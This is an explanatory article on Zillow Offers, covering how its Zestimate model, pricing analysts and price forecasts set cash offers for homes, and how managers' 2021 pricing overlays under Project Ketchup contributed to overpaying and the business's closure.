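# Zillow Offers and human adjustments to an algorithmic pricing model

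## What Zillow Offers was and how it ended

Zillow Offers was the home-buying arm of Zillow Group, a Seattle company that runs the most visited property website in the United States. Between April 2018 and November 2021 it bought houses for cash, made light repairs and put them back on the market. It decided what to pay using a valuation model, a staff of pricing analysts and a forecast of resale prices. In the summer of 2021 it paid too much for thousands of homes, and on 2 November Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

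Buying and selling houses was new to Zillow. The company became known in 2006 for the Zestimate, a free automated estimate of a home's current value, and made its money by selling estate agents advertising and the contact details of interested buyers. The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which lead plaintiff Jeremey Jaeger filed for Zillow shareholders in the federal court in Seattle, alleges that growth in that business had slowed by 2018 and that Zillow went looking for new revenue. No trial has tested the complaint's allegations, and some of the dates and counts below also come from it.

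### How an iBuyer earns its money

An iBuyer, short for "instant buyer", is a company that makes quick cash offers for homes, then lightly repairs and resells the ones it buys. Opendoor became the first in 2014. Offerpad followed in 2015 and Redfin, another property website, in 2017. Selling to an iBuyer is convenient because the seller avoids viewings, doesn't have to wait for a buyer's mortgage to be approved, and has considerable say over the moving date.

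She pays for that convenience with a fee. Lambert (2022), in *Zillow's $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster*, puts Zillow's fee at 5% to 9%. Little of it is left after the company covers the cost of owning the house for some months (taxes, utilities, upkeep and interest on the money it borrowed) and the cost of selling it again, including an agent's commission. An iBuyer can also try to sell related services to the people it deals with, such as a mortgage or the title and escrow work involved in closing a sale. These services stayed small at Zillow. According to Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, title and escrow services brought in $33 million that year, compared with almost $6 billion from the resale of homes.

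Accounts differ on how far Zillow also meant to profit from rising prices. Lambert describes a plan to find homes that were quickly gaining value and flip them. Rich Barton, Zillow's co-founder and chief executive, described a more cautious aim on the earnings call held on the day of the closure (Zillow, 2021). He said Zillow had meant to be a "market maker", a dealer who stands ready to buy and resell and takes a small margin on each trade without betting on where prices go. The company's public target fits his version. Zillow judged the business by its unit economics, the average gain or loss per home resold as a share of its price, after the costs of repair, holding and sale. It wanted that figure to stay between a 2% loss and a 2% gain (within 200 basis points of zero), and called these limits guardrails. At the 2021 average resale price of $387,600, 2% is about $7,750 a home.

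Lambert traced a two-storey home outside Cincinnati that was listed in mid-2021 for $338,500. Zillow paid $350,000 for it, relisted it almost immediately at $366,000, and sold it three months later for $329,000. The $21,000 loss was 6% of the purchase price, before any closing or carrying costs. A 5% fee on the purchase would have been $17,500, which would not have covered the loss.

Thin margins also explain why Zillow was in a hurry to grow. An iBuyer needs engineers, data, local staff and credit lines whether it buys a hundred homes a month or several thousand, and Jeremy Wacksman, Zillow's chief operating officer, told Lambert that only high volume could cover those fixed costs. Zillow's accounts support his claim. In the second quarter of 2021, the homes it resold earned 576 basis points on average, far above the guardrail. Yet the Homes segment, which included Zillow Offers, lost about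 $118 million before tax over the first half of that year.

Buying more homes spreads fixed costs, but it also magnifies the effect of pricing errors. Overpaying by 1% on an average-priced home costs roughly $3,900. Across the 1,856 homes Zillow bought in the first quarter of 2021, that would be about $7 million, and across the 9,680 it bought in the third quarter, over $37 million. Zillow also had to predict what each house would sell for three to six months after the offer.

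### From two test cities to 9,680 purchases in a quarter

Zillow announced in April 2018 that it would enter the market, starting with pilots in Phoenix and Las Vegas. By the end of that year it was buying in five metropolitan areas. In February 2019 Barton returned as chief executive and set a goal of 5,000 homes a month and $20 billion of revenue a year within three to five years. The revenue target followed from the number of homes, because an iBuyer books the whole resale price as revenue. Sixty thousand homes a year at Zillow's average price in 2020 come to about $19 billion. "We are in a race," Barton said that month, according to the shareholders' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint*. By the end of 2019 Zillow Offers was active in 22 markets.

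When the pandemic began in early 2020, Zillow stopped buying homes in all its markets, citing local health orders and the safety of staff and customers. It had resumed buying in all of them by early August. Many people in the trade, including Zillow's managers, had prepared for a slump, but the housing market boomed. Zillow had run down its inventory during the pause and entered 2021 with only $491 million worth of homes.

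Purchases in 2021 roughly doubled in the second quarter and more than doubled again in the third:

| Quarter of 2021 | Homes bought |
|---|---|
| First | 1,856 |
| Second | 3,805 |
| Third | 9,680 |

The first of these numbers had disappointed the company, and former employees say that management responded by adding to the prices that the model and the analysts had produced. In August Barton told investors that the business "continues to accelerate". Its buying did accelerate, and in the third quarter Zillow bought an average of more than 3,200 homes a month, almost two-thirds of a monthly goal it had set for 2024.

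Zillow resold 3,032 homes in the third quarter, fewer than a third of the number it bought. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that Zillow's inventory grew from 3,142 homes at the end of June to 9,790 at the end of September. Zillow's balance sheet listed those homes at $3.76 billion, and much of the money was borrowed. Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* for the quarter show $2.67 billion drawn on its credit facilities, four times the amount nine months earlier.

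On 18 October 2021 Zillow announced that it would sign no new contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year. It said it had more houses than its contractors could renovate. Zillow blamed labour and supply shortages, the Associated Press reported. Fifteen days later the board decided to close Zillow Offers, and the announcement led with a different reason. Zillow (2021) quoted Barton as saying, "We've determined the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated."

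Zillow kept buying homes after the closure because it had already signed contracts for thousands more. It expected to complete nearly 9,000 purchases in the last quarter of the year. The actual number seems to have been around 8,500, based on the 8,353 homes it sold that quarter and the number it held at the start and end. It completed the last purchases, worth $109 million, in January 2022.

### The size of the loss

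Writers mix up the several dollar figures given for the failure. Most of the confusion concerns the write-down, an accounting loss that a company books when property is worth less than the company paid for it. At the end of each quarter, Zillow compared what it had spent on the homes it still owned with what it now expected to sell them for, minus selling costs. If the expected amount was lower, Zillow booked the difference as a loss without waiting for the sale.

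| Amount | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $304 million | Write-down of homes in stock | Third quarter of 2021 |
| $240–265 million | Further losses that Zillow forecast on 2 November | Fourth quarter of 2021 |
| $93 million | Write-down that Zillow reported for that quarter | Fourth quarter of 2021 |
| $408 million | Write-downs of homes | Full year 2021 |
| $422 million | Loss of the Homes segment before tax | Third quarter of 2021 |
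| $881 million | Loss of the Homes segment before tax | Full year 2021 |
| $528 million | Net loss of the whole company | Full year 2021 |

Zillow's Homes segment lost $881.5 million before tax in 2021, according to the company's annual report. Some accounts mistakenly give this figure as the third-quarter write-down, but write-downs for the whole year made up less than half of it. The segment's costs also included salaries, marketing, holding and selling homes, $64 million of interest and $71 million for the closure. It had also lost $320 million in 2020, but it had never lost this much before. Zillow as a whole lost less because its older advertising business earned $545 million before tax that year.

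The "more than $500 million" reported on the day of the closure combined the third-quarter write-down with the forecast for the fourth. Zillow (2022) told shareholders in February that the fourth-quarter write-down was $93 million, much smaller than forecast, because homes had resold for more than it had expected in November. Zillow's totals differ slightly. The two quarters add up to $397 million, the letter to shareholders gives $405 million, and the annual report gives $408 million for the year. Zillow had overestimated future prices and then underestimated them within a few months. The homes it sold in the fourth quarter still lost an average of $24,738 each, or 619 basis points, before interest.

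The number of people who lost their jobs is uncertain. In its filings, Zillow gave only a percentage, about 25% of its workforce. Michigan Public (2021) put the workforce at more than 6,400, which would imply about 1,600 job losses, but GeekWire and Lambert both gave the figure as 2,000.

The sell-off went faster than planned. By early February 2022, Zillow had sold or agreed terms for more than 85% of the homes it expected to resell, and it now expected the sell-off to bring in more cash than it consumed. The Homes segment lost another $68 million before tax in the first quarter of 2022.

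### Two explanations, and where the evidence comes from

A pricing model learns from past sales, and its estimates are good as long as new sales resemble them. Distribution shift is a change in the world that makes a model's training data a poor guide to current cases. It can happen even when the software works correctly. For example, a model trained on years when prices rose by a few per cent would have no data resembling the spring of 2020, when the housing market briefly froze, or the following year, when prices climbed at a rate that Barton called unprecedented. It would still produce confident estimates. Ali Wolf, chief economist of the housing research firm Zonda, said "COVID broke our models" in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*. Distribution shift is also the usual argument for letting people adjust a model's output, since they may know of a change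 that its data does not yet reflect.

Zillow says it lost money because nobody could forecast house prices accurately enough in such a market, and that running a larger business on forecasts that poor would have been too risky. Former employees and the shareholders suing Zillow counter that managers who had fallen behind on their buying targets deliberately raised offers above the prices the company's own model and analysts had produced.

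Zillow's annual report attributes the write-downs to "unintentionally" buying homes at prices above its later estimates of what they would sell for. If the shareholders are right, the company at least intended to bid high, whatever it believed the homes would resell for.

The evidence comes from Zillow's own statements, press reports and court papers. Zillow's statements are the best source for quantities such as homes sold, money borrowed and losses booked, because securities law can make the company liable for misstating them. Its statements about blame, however, come from the executives whose decisions are in dispute. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, Bloomberg and *Business Insider* interviewed current and former employees, and nearly everything known about how Zillow changed its prices during 2021 first came from such interviews, many of them anonymous. The court papers add more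 accounts from former employees. But the shareholders' lawyers also drew on the same newspaper stories, at times quoting them at length, so a claim that appears in both the press and the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* may rest on a single witness.

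## How an offer was priced: the model, the analyst and the forecast

Zillow Offers used both software and employees to price a home. The process started with the Zestimate, an estimate of the home's current value. A pricing analyst adjusted that figure, and two more models projected it forward to the likely date of resale. Zillow presented the result to the owner as an initial offer. If the owner wanted to proceed, an inspector visited the house, and Zillow subtracted the cost of repairs to reach its final offer.

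Much of this outline was public at the time. Metz (2021), in *Zillow's home-buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI*, quoted similar steps from the web page where Zillow invited owners to sell. The details about analysts and inspectors come from the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint*, which relies on unnamed former employees whose accounts have not been tested at trial.

### How the Zestimate works

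Zillow builds the Zestimate from tax and property records, the listings that estate agents share with one another, and details that owners enter. In 2019 it added software that identifies features of a home in photographs. Zillow (2019) said the software could "identify and value improvements to individual homes".

Zillow's *Building the Neural Zestimate* describes the four stages of the calculation used until June 2021. Zillow first worked out how prices in a region, typically a county, had moved over time. It then restated old sales at current prices, so that a house sold for $300,000 in a county where prices had since risen by 20% counted as a $360,000 sale. It used these restated prices to train several models to estimate a home's value from its size, location and other features. Finally, it combined their estimates into one.

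The weak point was that Zillow trained the model of regional price movements separately from the models that valued a home's features. If the regional figure lagged behind the market, every restated sale price in that county was too low, and the later models learned from those prices.

On 15 June 2021 Zillow replaced the whole pipeline for off-market homes with a single neural network, a program that adjusts many internal weights until its outputs fit past examples. The idea came from the Zillow Prize, a $1 million public contest to improve on the company's valuations. The winning team beat Zillow's benchmark by about 13%. One of its members, Jordan Meyer, then joined Zillow and worked on valuations for Zillow Offers, according to Zillow's *Meet the brains behind the new Zestimate*.

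Zillow used one national model. A Zillow representative told The Batch, for *Home Sweet AI Appraised Home*, that it could do better than many local ones because sales in any given area are sparse. Location still matters a great deal in housing, so Zillow laid grids of several sizes over the map and gave the network each home's cell in every grid. The network could then learn from the few sales nearby and from the many in the wider region.

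Zillow also split the date of a sale into two inputs. One rises steadily over the years covered by the training data and captures the long-term trend. The other represents the time of year as a repeating cycle, so that late December is next to early January and the estimate doesn't jump at New Year.

Zillow (2021) announced that the new version would "react more quickly to current market trends". Price changes in recorded sales would reach the estimate sooner, which was an improvement when prices were climbing fast. But however good the network was, a Zestimate made in June could not include sales from October.

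The network also estimates a low and a high price for each home. On its Zestimate page, Zillow gives the example of a home with a Zestimate of $260,503 and a likely sale range of $226,638 to $307,394, or from 13% below the estimate to 18% above it. If the range is too wide, Zillow withholds the Zestimate.

### How far off it was

Zillow reports accuracy as a median error, meaning that in half of all sales the estimate was within this margin of the sale price. The company publishes separate error rates for homes on and off the market, and the rate is much higher for homes off the market.

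| Date | Listed homes | Unlisted homes |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | — | 13.6% |
| 2021, after the June update | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| July 2025 | 1.83% | 7.01% |
| August 2026 | 1.78% | 7.20% |

The August 2026 figures come from *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?* by Firks, an Illinois estate agent, who took them from Zillow's page. HomeLight's *What's the Most Accurate Home Value Website?* gives a similar error rate, 1.74%, for listed homes in May. The error rate for unlisted homes is slightly higher than when the neural version came out, although the market and the set of homes have changed since.

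Listed homes are easier to value because the asking price is one of the model's inputs. Firks adds that Zillow measures the error for these homes using the last Zestimate before the owner accepts a buyer's offer. By then an estate agent has usually walked through the house and helped to set a price, so the Zestimate reflects the agent's work.

Owners who asked Zillow for a cash offer would usually not have listed their homes yet, since avoiding a listing was much of the attraction. The relevant error for Zillow Offers was therefore the 6.9% for unlisted homes, which had been nearly a percentage point higher before the June update. At the average resale price of 2021, that error comes to about $26,700, more than three times the loss Zillow's guardrail allowed.

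A median also doesn't show how large the worst errors are. In Zillow's July 2025 figures for unlisted homes, 39% of estimates were within 5% of the sale price, 63% were within 10%, and about one in six missed by more than 20%.

Accuracy also varied by city, from a median error of 4.27% in Las Vegas to 11.37% in Pittsburgh. Of the 23 metropolitan areas where Zillow was using Zestimates as cash offers in February 2021, all but Miami and Tampa had a lower error than the national figure in the 2025 data. Those data don't show how accurate the model was in those areas in 2021, but they suggest that the national figure overstates the error Zillow Offers faced.

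More than a year after launching the neural version of the Zestimate, Zillow reported a median error of 7.49% for unlisted homes. It also reported that the estimates were about as likely to be too high as too low during a period of unusual price changes. If so, the Zestimate had no strong bias that would have led Zillow to overpay. But this is Zillow's own assessment, and it covers the estimates on its website, not the prices that Zillow Offers paid, which were set after several more steps.

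### The analyst's spreadsheet

Zillow says nobody at the company can change a particular home's Zestimate by hand. People applied their judgement at the next step, in a spreadsheet.

A former analyst who priced homes in a western state described the job for the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint*. He entered information about the home in a pre-programmed spreadsheet, and a machine-learning algorithm calculated an adjusted offer price. He could change values in the spreadsheet, so he influenced the price mostly through the algorithm's inputs. Zillow's page for sellers also mentioned facts supplied by the owner and comparable homes nearby, which are obvious sources for such changes.

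Analysts had plenty to correct. Public records are often out of date, and the Zestimate doesn't account for remodelling that the owner never reported to the tax assessor. Mike DelPrete, a property technology strategist at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Metz that an agent looking at a house can spot in one second a critical factor that no database holds. Zillow's analysts had a harder task than such an agent because they set the price before the company had inspected the home. They could choose poor comparisons or believe an owner's flattering description, and the information on their screens might not reveal a bad smell or a noisy road.

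The same former analyst said that Zillow judged his performance partly on the accuracy of his valuations and asked him to work out why certain homes hadn't sold after 60 or 90 days. If other analysts worked on the same terms, they had little reason to bid high just to win a house. But this is the account of one anonymous witness in a lawsuit against the company.

### From today's value to a resale price

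Even if the model and the analyst got a home's current value exactly right, Zillow couldn't sell the home until later. The owner could choose a closing date between seven and 90 days away, and Stanley Martin, a homebuilder whose customers could sell their old homes to Zillow, advertised a limit of eight months. After closing, Zillow had to repair the home, list it and wait for a buyer.

One of Zillow's models estimated how long the sale would take, and another estimated how the home's value would change in the meantime. Zillow later blamed its losses on the forecast of price changes.

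Price growth compounds, so if prices grow at a rate g each month, a home worth V today will be worth V × (1 + g)^m after m months. Suppose, for illustration, that Zillow correctly values a home at $387,600 and expects prices to rise by 1.5% a month for five months. The expected resale price is about $417,600. If prices rise by only 0.5% a month, the home will sell for about $397,400. Zillow would then be about $20,000 short of the price it expected, even though it valued the home correctly and prices kept rising. That shortfall is more than two and a half times the loss its guardrail allowed.

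An error in the waiting time also matters, because a slower sale gives the market longer to rise or fall and always adds costs. An employee told *Business Insider*, whose report the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* quotes, that holding a home cost Zillow about $225 a day on average. If that is right, a 30-day delay cost $6,750, most of a 2% margin.

Forecast errors are also harder to average out than errors about individual homes. Zillow may value one house too low because it doesn't know about an extension, and another too high because it doesn't know about a leaking roof. Over thousands of purchases, such mistakes partly cancel out, though not fully, because owners are more likely to accept a high offer than a low one. But a growth rate that is too high for Phoenix raises every offer there that week, so buying more homes there doesn't average out the error.

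More data about homes doesn't help much with this kind of error either. Nikhil Malik, who studies algorithmic pricing at the University of Southern California, told Metz that algorithms tend to be good at detailed short-term predictions but don't have enough data to learn about longer booms and busts. Zillow had records of millions of sales, but they covered only a few housing booms and busts.

### The inspection and the final offer

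The initial offer was the price at which Zillow expected to resell the home. If the owner agreed to continue, Zillow sent someone to check its information about the house and make a list, called the "scope", of the work needed before resale. Zillow priced the work and subtracted the total from the initial offer.

The inspector was the first person from Zillow to see the home, so the inspection was the company's best chance to catch a mistake in the valuation. But the inspector's main task was to estimate repair costs. One former employee described the estimator's job as inspecting homes that already had an initial offer and reporting the renovations they would need. Nima Shahbazi, who was on the team that won the Zillow Prize, gave Metz the example of a crack in the foundation. The Zestimate could not reflect the crack, and if the inspector also missed it, Zillow paid as much as it would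 have for a sound house.

A former renovations manager said in the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* that from late 2020 Zillow gave each home one of three ratings, which limited the work inspectors could call for. The lowest permitted little beyond touching up paint, and the highest allowed new carpets and floors. The ratings came from higher up in the company, and he didn't know how they were decided. A larger allowance for repairs meant a lower final offer, so too large an allowance could lose the seller, while one that was too small left Zillow either to pay the difference later or to sell a shabbier house.

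### The Zestimate as a live offer

On 25 February 2021 Zillow shortened the procedure for some owners by presenting the Zestimate as an initial cash offer to anyone who looked up an eligible home on its website. Claims Journal's *Zillow's Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push* (2021) put the number of eligible homes at more than 500,000 in 20 markets. By June about 900,000 homes in 23 markets were eligible, and Zillow expected the neural version of the Zestimate to add another 30%. Zillow attributed that expected increase to better accuracy, so it had presumably been choosing homes for which its estimates were more certain.

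Software alone produced the live offer. Zillow could hardly have had analysts review 900,000 homes one by one before posting prices. Zillow still inspected the home and could still adjust the offer, and The Real Deal's *Zillow using Zestimate to streamline cash offers for some homes* (2021) noted that the rest of the process would stay largely the same. Unlike an ordinary initial offer, a live offer also gave the home's current value, with no forecast. Zillow did not explain in its announcement whether it brought back the analyst and the forecast before making the final offer. Viet Shelton, a Zillow spokesman, later told Metz that Zillow Offers had used the Zestimate only as "a starting point".

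Zillow (2021) called the change a sign of the Zestimate's growing reliability and quoted a median error of 1.9%, which was the rate for listed homes. The announcement left out the much higher rate for unlisted homes.

Zillow's executives had a more direct argument for the accuracy of their offers. Stan Humphries, the chief analytics officer and creator of the Zestimate, told Bloomberg television on the same day that Zillow had checked the sale prices of homes whose owners refused its offer and sold in the traditional way. "Those homes are selling for less than 1% difference than our offers," he said. Two weeks later Wacksman, the chief operating officer, said the sale prices were "virtually the same" as the offers. "It's a basis point off," he said, which is about $39 on an average home.

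Humphries and Wacksman were talking about offers, so the analysts' corrections may explain part of the improvement on the Zestimate's own error. But the gap of one basis point is almost certainly an average. If Zillow offers $400,000 for each of two homes, and one sells for $370,000 and the other for $430,000, the average gap is zero even though each offer was off by $30,000. The check also left out every home Zillow bought, so refused offers are a poor test of which homes it was overpaying for.

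### One offer in dollars

The example below follows one home through the ordinary procedure. All its inputs are invented. The repair bill is within the $8,000 to $10,000 that one former employee gave as the average before Zillow cut back on renovations in spring 2021, and the fee is at the low end of the range Lambert reported.

| Step | Who or what set the amount | Change | Price so far |
|---|---|---|---|
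| Zestimate | Valuation model | | $380,000 |
| New kitchen missing from the records | Pricing analyst | +$5,000 | $385,000 |
| Price growth of 2% over four months until resale | Forecasting models | +$7,700 | $392,700 (initial offer) |
| Repairs | Inspector, within Zillow's limits | −$9,000 | $383,700 (final offer) |
| Fee of 5% | Zillow | −$19,185 | $364,515 (paid to the seller, before taxes and closing costs) |

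A live offer on the same home would have opened at $380,000, without the kitchen or the forecast.

If every estimate is right, Zillow pays the seller $364,515, spends $9,000 on repairs and resells the home for $392,700. That leaves $19,185, exactly its fee, to cover the costs of holding and selling the home. This example assumes that those costs use up the whole fee, so Zillow breaks even.

Each of the following examples changes only one estimate. If the Zestimate was 6.9% too high and the analyst didn't notice, the error is about $26,200, more than the entire fee. If the inspector missed $10,000 of foundation work, Zillow loses about 2.5% of the resale price. If house prices stay flat for four months instead of rising by 2%, the home sells for $385,000 and the loss is $7,700. That is 2% of the price, at the edge of the guardrail, and every other home bought on the same forecast also loses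 2%.

The forecast can also be too low. If prices rise by 6% over the four months, the home sells for $408,100 and Zillow makes an unplanned $15,400. But an owner who sees her neighbours' house prices rising that fast may well turn down $383,700, in which case Zillow makes nothing. Zillow's results in early 2021 broadly fit this pattern. The homes it resold in the first quarter earned an average of 549 basis points before interest, far above the guardrail, but it bought fewer homes than it had planned. On 4 May Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, told investors that Zillow was still refining its models "to catch up with the rapid acceleration in home price appreciation".

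## Raising the offers: Project Ketchup and the overlays

Zillow's first pricing mistake of 2021 was to offer too little. House prices had risen faster than it forecast over the winter, so it earned more on each resale than planned and bought fewer homes. Unit economics before interest were 668 basis points in the last quarter of 2020 and 549 in the first quarter of 2021, both above the guardrail. The 549 basis points came to nearly $20,000 on an average home sold that quarter.

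Zillow didn't want that much profit. The company kept its target low so that owners wouldn't feel lowballed, which could put off future sellers, according to *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article that draws on interviews with current and former employees. Zillow was also losing homes because its offers were low. It bought 1,856 in the first quarter, only 67 more than in the quarter before, and sold 1,965, so its inventory shrank when it meant to grow.

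Information about Zillow's response comes mainly from unnamed employees, including five former employees who spoke to the lawyers behind the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint*. No trial has tested their accounts, and none will if the court approves the settlement reported in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* (Bishop, 2026).

One of the five was a senior data scientist who forecast how many homes Zillow would buy. He attended monthly planning meetings of about 50 people, who in the first half of 2021 often discussed missed purchasing goals and whether the model of price growth needed correcting. Zillow tracked how much homes gained in value between the offer and the closing of the purchase. He learned that, based on these gains, the company had concluded it was "under-modeling" price growth, earning too much on each sale and gaining too little market share.

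By spring, Zillow was on course to miss its annual purchasing target by a wide margin and was falling behind Opendoor. "This is code red," Joshua Swift, the senior vice president in charge of Zillow Offers, told a virtual meeting, according to a person who attended and spoke to Parker and Putzier. Swift declined to comment.

The diagnosis was probably right, but part of the evidence for it was old. Zillow resold homes months after pricing them, so the 549-basis-point margin mostly reflected forecasts from the second half of 2020. It was weaker evidence about the forecasts Zillow was making in April, and it couldn't show how fast prices would rise in the autumn.

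### What Zillow could have changed

Zillow could have retrained its valuation models on recent sales, as it did with the neural Zestimate on 15 June. But retraining improves only the estimate of a home's current value, not the growth forecast.

Changing the growth forecast would have directly addressed the error identified in the planning meetings. It would also have raised offers more for homes that Zillow expected to hold longer. If Zillow had raised expected growth by half a percentage point a month, the owner of a home expected to resell in three months would have received about 1.5% more, and the owner of one expected to resell in six months about 3% more. Staff could then have compared the new rate with actual prices every month and lowered it when the market cooled.

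An overlay is quicker than changing the model, because a company can add or remove it without retraining or re-estimating anything. But the number alone doesn't show why somebody added it. An extra 4% might reflect a belief that prices will grow faster, a belief that the analysts value homes too low, or a decision to outbid Opendoor and accept a thinner margin. Zillow would need different evidence to check each reason, and a different signal for when to remove the overlay.

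Zillow could also have bought fewer homes and kept its unplanned profit until it understood the market better. That would have been expensive for a business built on volume. Barton told investors in May that Zillow was "leaning in" and would add a net 2,000 people during 2021, many of them for Zillow Offers. Without more purchases, many of the new staff would have had too little to do.

According to the data scientist, Zillow raised its offers with an overlay and did not adjust its algorithms to do so.

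### Project Ketchup

Zillow called its drive to buy more homes Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with Opendoor. The property trade publication Inman (2021), summarising *Business Insider*'s interviews with employees, reported that some staff received T-shirts with the Zillow logo in red. Bloomberg reported water bottles made to look like ketchup containers and a bottle of Heinz ketchup.

Former employees give start dates for Project Ketchup between February and June 2021. They worked in different departments and may be remembering when they first heard of it. A renovations manager in the Southwest recalled a company call about the project in February or March but said that it "kicked in" in April.

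They also remember different aims. The data scientist said that management told a planning meeting in May or June that it would raise offers "aggressively" to keep up with a hot market, and that the company was willing to take more risk. A renovations manager in the Southeast understood that Zillow was paying more to win market share. An accountant told *Business Insider* that losing some money at first was part of the plan.

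Zillow's aim would determine when it stopped raising offers. If it was correcting a low forecast, it should have stopped once it expected resales to fall inside the guardrail. If it was buying market share, it would stop when purchases reached the plan, even if the margin had gone. The data scientist thought the project had unofficially ended around August, when Zillow could see that it would reach its annual purchasing goal. That timing fits a drive for volume. He did not think Zillow removed the overlays then.

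### How much Zillow added

The former pricing analyst in a western state who explained the offer spreadsheet also gave the fullest description of the overlays. Around March 2021, he said, he began getting weekly emails telling him not to be "alarmed" if his values changed because of the Offer Calibration System (OCS). The spreadsheet now sometimes added an OCS value to the price it had calculated.

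At first the additions were around $10,000 and affected about 10% of offers. They grew larger in April and May. He once priced a home at $800,000 and then saw $75,000 added to the price. The largest addition he could recall was $100,000. By the summer almost every other offer had an OCS value, he said, and by September 90% did. He understood from conversations with analysts elsewhere that the same was happening across the country.

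The data scientist, who saw totals rather than individual homes, described a "Gross Pricing Overlay" that included the OCS. He believed Zillow first applied it around the end of May or the beginning of June, raising offers by an average of about 400 basis points (4%). Further increases through July brought the total to between 700 and 800 basis points. His figures were national averages, and the amounts differed by region. At the average resale price in 2021, 4% is about $15,500 and 8% is about $31,000.

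Both start dates could be right if the OCS came first and Zillow later made it part of a larger overlay. The sizes are harder to reconcile. Parker and Putzier's sources said that the gross pricing overlay could add "as much as 7%", which is incompatible with an average of 7% to 8%. The analyst's $75,000 addition, at 9.4% of the home's price, also exceeds that maximum. But Parker and Putzier describe the gross pricing overlay as only one of several automatic additions, so the data scientist's figure may include others.

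It is also unclear whether the analyst's average covers every offer or only the offers that Zillow raised. If Zillow raised half its offers in the summer and the average over all of them was 7.5%, it raised those offers by 15% on average. His dates are approximate too. He said that Zillow kept adding OCS values until November, although it stopped signing new contracts on 18 October.

Other accounts roughly support the size of the overlays. Bloomberg, as quoted in the shareholders' complaint, reported that Zillow sometimes added tens of thousands of dollars to its software's prices in a process called "offer calibration". The southeastern renovations manager said that by mid-summer Zillow was paying $30,000 to $100,000 above the initial Zestimate in his market. Besides any overlay, that gap included the analyst's corrections and some months of expected price growth, which were already part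 of an ordinary offer.

Zillow's results allow a rough check on whether the overlay was too large from the start. Zillow earned 549 basis points on the homes it resold in the first quarter. If it had paid 400 basis points more for them, it would still have earned about 150, well inside the guardrail. If it had paid 700 to 800 more, it would have lost about 150 to 250, close to the lower limit or beyond it. This estimate treats an extra 1% on the offer as a 1% loss at resale, which is accurate enough here. It also assumes that prices would keep exceeding the old forecast by as much as they had over the winter. If so, the first overlay was a reasonable correction, but the later increases left no room for error.

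### Smaller deductions for repairs

Zillow could also pay sellers more by deducting less for repairs. The southwestern renovations manager said the average repair bill per home fell from between $8,000 and $10,000 to about $4,500 starting in May 2021. The manager in the Southeast said the share of acquired homes that Zillow gave the lowest of its three repair ratings rose from about 40% in the first quarter to between 50% and 60% by mid-summer.

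Zillow also lowered the rates it paid contractors. A former renovation superintendent heard from colleagues that the cut was about 20% across the board, though the one rate he cited, for fencing, fell from $22 to $19 a foot, or about 14%. A contractor in southern California told *Business Insider* that Zillow paid $1.35 a foot for painting when Redfin paid $2.25.

A smaller repair bill doesn't necessarily cost Zillow anything. If it deducts $4,500 from its offer instead of $9,000 and then spends only $4,500 on repairs, the seller gets more, the contractor gets less, and Zillow's total spending hardly changes. Zillow loses money later if buyers pay less for a house with stained carpets, or if contractors turn down the work, as many did that summer.

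Waiving the deduction is more expensive because Zillow then pays the seller as if the house needed no work and also pays the contractor. The southeastern manager said Zillow was often waiving some or all of the deduction by June or July. The southwestern manager said Zillow began covering repair costs during Project Ketchup.

The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* presents these changes as a way to win more sellers, and *Business Insider*'s sources agreed. Some of the changes may have been ordinary cost-cutting. The southwestern manager said his team had proposed the shorter repair lists after looking for work that a house didn't need in order to sell. He said the practice spread to only some markets. The southeastern manager's boss told him the purpose was to resell homes faster. In August, Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, told investors that lower renovation, holding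 and selling costs had improved unit economics by 353 basis points in a year, and called the savings "largely durable".

Zillow also seems to have reduced its fee for some owners. Parker and Putzier describe a couple in Winter Springs, Florida, who sold their house to Zillow in July. Local agents had recommended listing it for $440,000 but thought it could sell for more. Zillow offered just over $450,000 and charged a fee of 0.1%, or about $450. At 5%, the low end of Zillow's usual range, the fee would have been about $22,500. This is a single sale, and Parker and Putzier don't explain why the fee was so low.

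The table shows the effect of these changes on the invented home used earlier, which Zillow expected to resell for $392,700 after four months. In every row, Zillow spends $9,000 on repairs, charges a 5% fee and has the same holding and selling costs as before.

| Change to the offer | Final offer | Result if prices rise 2% | Result if prices rise 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $383,700 | $0 | +$15,400 |
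| Overlay of 4% | $399,400 | −$14,900 | +$500 |
| Overlay of 7.5% | $413,200 | −$28,000 | −$12,600 |
| Overlay of 7.5% and no deduction for repairs | $422,200 | −$36,500 | −$21,100 |

If prices rise by 6% when the model expected 2%, the 4% overlay uses up the unplanned profit and Zillow almost exactly breaks even, roughly as it said it wanted to. With the 7.5% overlay, Zillow loses 3% of the resale price even if prices rise by that 6%. If it also waives the repair deduction, prices have to rise by about 11.5% in four months for it to break even.

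### The purchases that followed

Purchases rose from 1,856 in the first quarter to 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third, an increase the shareholders attribute to the overlays. In August 2021, Zillow instead told shareholders that the record second quarter reflected stronger pricing models, more automation and the appeal of the service to customers. Allen Parker mentioned the neural Zestimate in particular.

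Neither the Gross Pricing Overlay nor the neural Zestimate explains the second quarter's purchases well. Zillow counted a purchase when the sale closed, and owners could choose a closing date up to 90 days away. By the data scientist's account, Zillow introduced the overlay with about a month of the quarter left. It began using the neural Zestimate with 15 days left. Many of the 3,805 owners whose sales closed that quarter must have accepted their offers before either change.

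Earlier changes probably account for some of the growth. If the analyst is right, the first OCS values date from March. Zillow had been presenting Zestimates as live offers since February and had also raised its offers somewhat over the winter. Allen Parker said in May that sharper pricing had brought unit economics about 120 basis points closer to the guardrail than in the previous quarter.

The third quarter fits the overlays better. The southwestern manager said that the number of homes to renovate in his areas began to jump in July, from 70 or 80 a month to as many as 300. According to Inman, an employee in southern California told *Business Insider* that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, above the 50% to 60% that executives wanted, and that no one slowed the purchases.

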